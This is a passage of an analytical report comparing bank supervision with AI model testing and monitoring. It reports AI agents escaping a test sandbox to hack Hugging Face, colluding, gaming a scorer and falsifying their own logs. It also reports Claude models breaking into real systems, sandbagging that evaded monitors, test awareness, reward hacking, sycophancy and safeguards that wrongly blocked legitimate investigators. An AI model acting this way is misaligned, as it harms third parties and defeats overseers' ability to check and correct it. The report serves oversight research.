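- **Rotation.** Agencies limit how long an examiner can lead the team at one bank. SVB's change of teams in 2021 shows both sides of this. New people quickly found what their predecessors had overlooked, and then hesitated for nine months to contradict them. But the new team was also larger and had more specialists, so its success may have had little to do with fresh eyes. At JPMorgan, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that turnover in the New York Fed's team in 2011 had cost it knowledge about the risky office.
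- **A second set of eyes.** After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve put the largest banks under a committee of senior supervisors from several cities, joined by economists and market specialists. Examiners could raise a concern there informally, with less risk to their careers. Tarullo, who was a governor when the committee began, thinks it works better than the arrangements for other banks but finds its success hard to evaluate. Some of the staff involved say that it became rigid over time.
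- **Moving examiners out of the bank.** The international team that reviewed the OCC in 2013 favoured this, as a way to keep examiners objective. Judging by Beyhaghi and colleagues' results for remote and distant examiners, the move probably costs some information, but their study did not test whether those examiners were also more independent.

If fear of being overruled is the main problem, none of these measures addresses it directly, because a newly rotated examiner in an office across town still reports to the same superiors.

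### Tarullo's verdict on supervision

Tarullo thinks supervision is necessary and usually fairly effective, but will keep failing occasionally, sometimes spectacularly, even under leaders who want it to be strict. He argues that nobody can directly observe a bank's chance of failing, unlike the factory smoke that an environmental agency can measure, so banking rules set minimum levels of things that can be counted, such as capital. A bank can meet all these minimums while becoming much riskier, as SVB did, and supervisors are there to notice when that happens.

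In good times, almost nobody wants banks to lend less, which makes it harder for supervisors to restrain them. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many of them after heavy losses on such loans. Supervisors are also more likely to be challenged for being too strict than too lenient, because banks complain about strict examiners and outsiders rarely learn about lenient ones.

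The most original part of the argument is that senior officials who want strict supervision can make it both too harsh and too lax at the same bank. They tell examiners which risks to check, the list grows, and examiners protect themselves by working through it carefully. Examiners then have less time and less reason to look for dangers that are not on the list, and they may press banks to fix minor problems that are on it. SVB's 31 findings roughly fit this pattern.

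This remains a theory about incentives, based partly on conversations and three failures. The examination evidence from several countries suggests that supervisors do better on average than the failures imply. Tarullo accepts this but doubts that average performance is good enough when a few large failures can start a crisis.

Tarullo considers small reforms worthwhile but insufficient, and thinks AI may be the best hope. In his proposal, a model would analyze the banks' data along with confidential examination records and flag anything unusual. Examiners would have to investigate each flag and record what they decided, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Career concerns would not influence the model's flags, so it could identify a risk that nobody had made a priority. The Federal Reserve already had a model that flagged SVB's liquidity, but it lacked the second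 half of the proposal, a rule requiring someone to respond to the warning and sign the response.

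## Tests of AI models before release: what they find and miss

Unlike bank supervisors, AI developers do much of their checking before release. Their tests are good at finding dangerous abilities such as hacking, and in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shelved a model it had planned to release in October because of test results. The tests are much worse at finding rare failures, and a model may behave differently during a test than in real use. Researchers at OpenAI have forecast how often a new model would misbehave with real users and then checked the forecasts, much as Cole and Gunther did with bank failures.

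### What developers test and who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on September 3, shows the range of testing. OpenAI tested how well the model could find and exploit security flaws, and how easily users could get it to help with something harmful. It also tested whether the model kept to its task when working on a computer, whether an attacker could take it over by planting instructions, and how it treated users under 18.

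Some of these tests measure ability, and others measure alignment, meaning whether a model keeps to the goals and limits people have set for it. OpenAI now requires alignment tests before its own staff can use a model, as well as before the public can.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, bars it from releasing a model that reaches the level called High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and outsiders have no vote in it.

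### What government testers get to see

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for hacking ability, for chemical and biological risks, and for signs that they would sabotage the work people give them. It has tested some models before release, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but it depends on the companies for access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By then Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

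The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was recently renamed. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

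The public sees little of this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, though NIST still lists some newer items, including draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves what people can do and one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August.

A 2026 executive order created a separate process for testing models' hacking ability. If a model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks its developer to provide it for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get access. That is less than half the 66 days Italian inspectors spend on average at a small cooperative bank. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet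 it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Unlike a bank, which must accept its examiners, an AI developer can refuse any of these government testers. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order cannot be read as requiring licensing or advance clearance. In December the leading companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but this agreement is also voluntary.

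### What the tests have caught

Tests are most convincing when a model succeeds at something dangerous. While testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that it could combine flaws in a web browser so that opening a single file let the model run commands on the computer running the browser. The model also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. It responded by strengthening its safeguards, then released the model.

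On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, and expected it to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and one of whether it reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

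Nobody can check whether OpenAI was right, because the public never used the model. The same problem arises when a bank raises capital after a rating of 5 and survives. But OpenAI did act on a bad result from its own tests with a launch only weeks away, which answers one doubt about companies testing their own models.

Two testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI judged it better at staying within its authorised scope. On September 28, AISI reported that in its own simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models had. Both findings may be correct,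 because a model can misbehave less on average and still be worse in a particular dangerous situation. OpenAI's simulation used ordinary work, in which a model probably has few occasions to attack anyone, while AISI looked at one kind of harm.

AISI found another problem while testing for something else. It ran the same hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and reported that in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the agents' full ability, so they reached the internet without breaking out of the test environment. AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts and had no purpose-built system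 for watching the runs live.

Customers would normally have the filters on, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often these models would do the same in ordinary use. Still, in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. AISI would have missed this if it had recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge. It has also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have another reason to read what an agent did before they trust its score.

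### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate p could still be above zero. To work out how high it could plausibly be, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run of n trials would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in 10 million uses.

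| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But 10 million uses is not many. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), models in use handle billions of requests a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands.

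The limits also assume that the tester recognises every failure and that the trials resemble real use. If graders miss half of the failures, 10,000 apparently clean trials are consistent with up to 6,000 failures in 10 million uses. Testers often choose unusually difficult prompts. A clean result on those is more reassuring than the table suggests for the situations they cover, but it gives no limit for situations that nobody thought to include.

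Repeating the same prompts only partly helps. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) drew 9,000 responses from each model, but all from the same 90 prompts. The repetition showed that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in how many failures to expect at scale. How the models compared also depended on what counted as a failure. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.1 percent of its responses. Google's Gemma produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.1 percent of its responses.

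Few testers can run 30 million trials for each kind of failure they worry about. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to extrapolate from small tests instead. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. They measured this probability, p, for each request in a test set and converted it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

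The score of the riskiest request rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten riskiest requests in the test set, then extended it to predict the highest score in a much larger set.

The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The larger sets were computer-written requests from the same source as the test, so the researchers did not check their forecasts against real users, whose requests change over time.

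### When a model can recognise a test

More trials are of limited use if the model behaves differently during them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it which were tests. It identified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from standard tests, and wrongly classed 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as a question that read like an exam.

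A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. So Williams and colleagues also counted how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen. It did so in 62 to 76 percent of samples from alignment tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations. Explicit statements that it was in a test were less common, appearing in 1 to 27 percent of samples from alignment tests and 0.018 percent of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in more realistic tests.

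Models may behave better when they detect a test, much as some banks correct their accounts just before an examination. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified AISI by name, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

### Forecasts checked against real use

To make tests resemble ordinary use, Williams and colleagues built them from real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The forecast was simply the share of bad replies:

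forecast rate = replies graded as misbehaviour ÷ replies generated

After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compared the two rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The test on GPT-5.4 was the strictest, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. However, they had adjusted the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not strictly made in advance. They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. The other used OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, which covers only nine of the 20 kinds. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to the real rate.

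| Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation beat "no change" | Simulation beat difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |

The simulation's forecasts were only slightly better than assuming no change, and on the researchers' main statistical measure they were no better. They did better where the new model differed from the old one, which is where a forecast is most useful. But developers do not know in advance which behaviours will change, so the overall result matters too.

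The simulation was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 84 percent of the time across the releases studied. Where the researchers could also use the difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the prompts 54 percent, which is close to chance. OpenAI chose those prompts because they had caused problems before, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but poor at predicting how common a problem will be.

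The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

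Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search for new problems found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have had a warning if it had used the method. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

This study has a weaker check on its results than the bank forecasting tests, which used publicly known bank failures. OpenAI supplied the conversations, the forecasts and the graders that measured the outcome. If the graders miss some kind of deception, it will be absent from both the forecast and the result, and the forecast will still look accurate.

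Outsiders can repeat part of the work. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better-behaved of two models 64 percent of the time. These forecasts are too inaccurate to settle a close decision, but an outside evaluator could use them to question a company's own figures.

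Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore took about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff and had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the second model had the original code and records of past responses, among other help, a third model trying to tell real transcripts from simulated ones was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

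Even a realistic simulation can miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10 percent chance of including it.

### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A model may fail a test of a dangerous skill because the test allowed it too little computing power. Testers limit how much computing power an agent can use on each task, partly to save money. AISI found that raising those limits changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. An attacker with a larger budget than the tester might therefore be able to do more with the same model.

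Refusals also limit what tests can find. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. AISI found no confirmed instances of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research, and testers can't tell how a model would have done work it refused. Removing safeguards, as developers often do for CAISI, helps testers learn what a model can do, but not how the released version will behave.

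A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on evaluations without its monitors detecting it, and found that it could. OpenAI stresses that the model was following instructions, and its other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules. But the monitors rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the monitors could reliably detect underperformance.

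### Changes after release

A model's test results can go out of date faster than a bank examiner's rating, because a developer or user can change what the model does in a day.

Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show whether the method can cope with a sudden expansion in what a model can do. New tools are one cause of such an expansion. Replaying more old conversations would not solve this problem, because they contain no examples of people using a tool that did not exist yet.

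Further training can also undo a safeguard that worked when testers checked it. In October 2026 AISI reported on open protein models, which researchers can download and train further. Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. AISI found that this worked but did not necessarily last once someone trained the model on new data. Testers therefore need to try retraining a model that anyone can download before they conclude that it lacks an ability.

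Behaviour can change even without a new tool or a new model. Williams and colleagues tracked each kind of misbehaviour over the weeks after a release. For the median kind, the rate varied more within a single release than between one release and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. The researchers could not isolate the cause, because OpenAI had updated the models' standing instructions during these periods and people may also have been using ChatGPT differently. For many kinds of misbehaviour, a rate measured accurately before release could be wrong within weeks.

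## Records of AI systems in use: what monitoring finds and how quickly

Monitoring a model in use can reveal problems that tests before release didn't cover, but usually only after some harm has happened. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, developers took from three days to about seven months to notice the problem, and users or victims sometimes noticed first. Companies have published a few figures on how many records they search and how many incidents they find, but nobody seems to have estimated how many incidents they miss.

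### From a flag to a decision

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores each message or action by how likely it is to be harmful. The classifier has to use little compute because it runs on everything. A slower, more capable model can then examine whatever the classifier flags, and people read the cases that remain. Reviewers may also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which helps show what the classifier misses.

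According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI now monitors its own research in roughly this order. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Automated investigators then go through the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or destructive behaviour. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the activity. This rule matters as much as the classifiers because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

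If a customer is causing the problem, investigators look at the whole account, since a message can seem harmless on its own but not as part of a week of activity. They can then ban the account and warn possible victims. Users and victims also complain to the company, sometimes about things its classifiers weren't built to detect.

The company's own staff see most of these results. Outsiders usually learn of a case only if the company or a victim publishes it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but builds it from news articles, so an incident that no journalist hears about cannot appear there. The monitor classes one entry, OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), as a "hazard" instead of an "incident" because it concerns a warning and not an event. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies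 to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

### A hundred harmful conversations in ten million

Suppose that people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot and 100 of them are harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

correct flags = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false flags = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

As in the earlier example of a million conversations, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a person needs three minutes to read each flagged conversation, reading them all takes about 500 hours. For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 105,000.

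If a second model reviews the flagged conversations, keeps 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1 percent of the harmless ones, people have to read about 190 conversations instead of 10,095. About 90 of the 190 are harmful, and the second model wrongly discards about five other harmful ones. This estimate is probably optimistic, because harmless conversations that the first detector wrongly flagged are likely to be hard for the second to classify too.

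False alarms also affect people with legitimate requests. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own servers.

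### 481 million transcripts

The largest published count comes from Anthropic's search of its own test and training records. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had carried out the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

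That review had left out some runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in one of those runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, according to its later assessment of the incidents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed all of them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

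The search flagged 2.3 million transcripts per incident, but most of these flags were not false alarms in the usual sense, because a transcript can contain a web address without any misbehaviour. Finding the four incidents again was a fairly easy test, since Anthropic already knew about them. The search also covered old records, so it doesn't show how well a monitor would work on live customer traffic.

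Anthropic tested its current monitors on the three incidents it studied closely. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The hacking classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three incidents, and those in its coding tool's automatic mode would have blocked two. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim as true. Bank examiners face a similar risk when they rely on a manager's explanation.

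Three incidents are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Anthropic also chose the monitors after learning what had gone wrong, so the results are better evidence of how monitoring would handle a repeat of these incidents than of how it would handle a new kind.

### Four cases compared

The table gives the main facts about four cases. The last row combines the four incidents that Anthropic found in its records.

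| Case | Who noticed first | Time until the developer knew | What earlier tests had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Probably users | About 3 days | Mostly good results, with no test for flattery |
| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | Anthropic | Unknown, as Anthropic gave no start date | Not covered in Anthropic's report |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | 9 days | No release tests, as the main model was internal |
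| Break-ins by Claude during tests, 2026 | Anthropic | Up to about 7 months | No warning from audits before release |

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

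OpenAI watched early use over the next two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the company acted after widespread complaints. OpenAI says it watched both user feedback and internal signals, so it isn't clear which convinced it.

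OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated evaluations of the update were mostly positive, and that the small group of users who tried it before its full release seemed to like it. No test measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

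People often enjoy flattery, at least in a short trial, and OpenAI thinks that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have made it more flattering. The complaints that followed were more informative than the ratings because users could describe what bothered them.

This was about as easy a case as monitoring gets, because millions of people could see the problem, none of them had a reason to hide it, and OpenAI still had the old model ready. It also led OpenAI to add a check for flattery to the tests it runs before each release.

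### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

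Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and informing victims and the authorities. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, but doesn't say when the attack began. The ten days therefore cover only the investigation, and the attack could have gone undetected for anything from days to months before that.

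The case is good evidence that a developer can catch skilled attackers who are trying to stay hidden, apparently before anyone outside the company had reported them. We can learn little from it about how often that happens. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it would have missed any part of the campaign that used another company's model.

Anthropic doesn't say in its report whether tests before release had suggested that Claude could do this. The company had expected such abilities to grow, but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. Tests can measure a model's hacking ability, but someone has to look at accounts to identify which customers use it for espionage.

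### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, including a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release. The company turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The internal research model did most of the damage.

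OpenAI had already had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security monitor flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service, another alert led responders to evidence that the agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the service. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

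The monitors had therefore worked, at least in part, two weeks before the break-in. People at OpenAI followed up the alert and identified its source, but OpenAI says that leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. By contrast, nobody followed up when a Federal Reserve model flagged Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its AI-assisted system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion, and its security team cut off the agents' network access on July 13. Hugging Face could have responded faster, because several layers of its security had produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them in time or raised their priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

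On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, a new alert about activity inside OpenAI led its staff to stop the test. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because of the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

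Neither of the usual forms of oversight covered this activity. Release tests are for models that a company plans to release, which did not include the main model, and customer monitoring did not apply because there were no customers. OpenAI did monitor its models' reasoning internally, but mostly when its staff used them for coding, and much less during training and tests. Here the dangerous activity took place during a test, so the test needed its own monitoring.

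OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight. An earlier page would have helped only if staff had then stopped the test, which they did not do on June 27. The 30-minute rule addresses the failure to stop a test more directly than better detection does.

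When OpenAI reviewed the training records after the incident, it also found that the main model had increasingly probed its surroundings for forbidden shortcuts during part of its training, and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

### METR's investigation

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

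About 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI's own figures support this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

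METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents looking for the answers. The difference matters for monitor design because an agent studying the scorer is trying to deceive part of the system that checks it.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if METR's transcripts differed from those logs, but investigators should be less confident in transcripts alone after this case.

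METR had unusually good access, including more than a thousand transcripts with the models' full reasoning. There were still limits:

- OpenAI set the dates under investigation, which left out the incidents in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI itself. METR did not examine how OpenAI had responded.
- There was too much to read. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the activity.
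- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, this took out nothing important to its conclusions.

METR also admits to a conflict of interest, though it took no payment for the work. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. Bank examiners have less reason to worry about losing access, because banks must accept them.

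### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic's four incidents went undetected for longer, though each involved a single agent and less damage. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside contractor. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because someone had set up the environment wrongly.

In the most serious case for the victim, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The site's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour. It was the only check known to have reacted at the time, and it did not reveal who was responsible. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three organisations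 in the first group of incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic began searching existing logs on July 23, 2026, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. If it had looked in April, it might have prevented the later ones. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. This was probably because nobody had thought of testing a model in the situation that monitoring later revealed, rather than because the behaviour was rare. When Anthropic later built a test resembling one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. A modest number of trials in that situation would have been enough to find the problem.

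Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Early reports of an incident are useful for warning others, but they may be wrong about the cause.

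### How much monitoring misses

Most monitoring finds harm after it has begun. A live monitor can prevent harm by blocking an action, but a false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so developers have reason to block only when they are fairly sure the action is harmful. Reviewing old records doesn't interrupt work, but it can't undo a break-in.

Companies also decide what to tell the public. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the break-in, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to an earlier post (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full technical report, published a month later, was far more detailed, but some things remained undisclosed, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Counting published cases is therefore a poor way to compare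 companies, because a company that looks harder and reports more will seem to have more problems.

Privacy limits what anyone can review. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and could reasonably object to a stranger reading those conversations. A company that has promised a business customer not to keep its data can't review that customer's past conversations when it learns of a new danger. With open models, there may be no records to review. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, none of the attack data left its systems. This was an advantage for Hugging Face, but it would be just as useful to a criminal.

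No company or outside researcher seems to have published an estimate of the share of harmful uses that monitoring detects. One possible method is to run two separate searches and see how far their findings overlap:

total cases ≈ (cases found by A × cases found by B) ÷ cases found by both

If one search finds 20 cases, another finds 30, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is about 50 (20 × 30 ÷ 12). The searches have found 38 of these and missed about 12. The estimate is sound only if the two searches miss cases independently of each other. A case that misleads one monitor will often mislead another, as Mythos 5's reasoning might, and the estimate is then too low.

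A company can also plant harmful cases and count how many its monitors catch. This would give a detection rate, but only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. OpenAI is adding automated probes that do something similar for its research systems.

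## Evaluators inside AI companies: the first results

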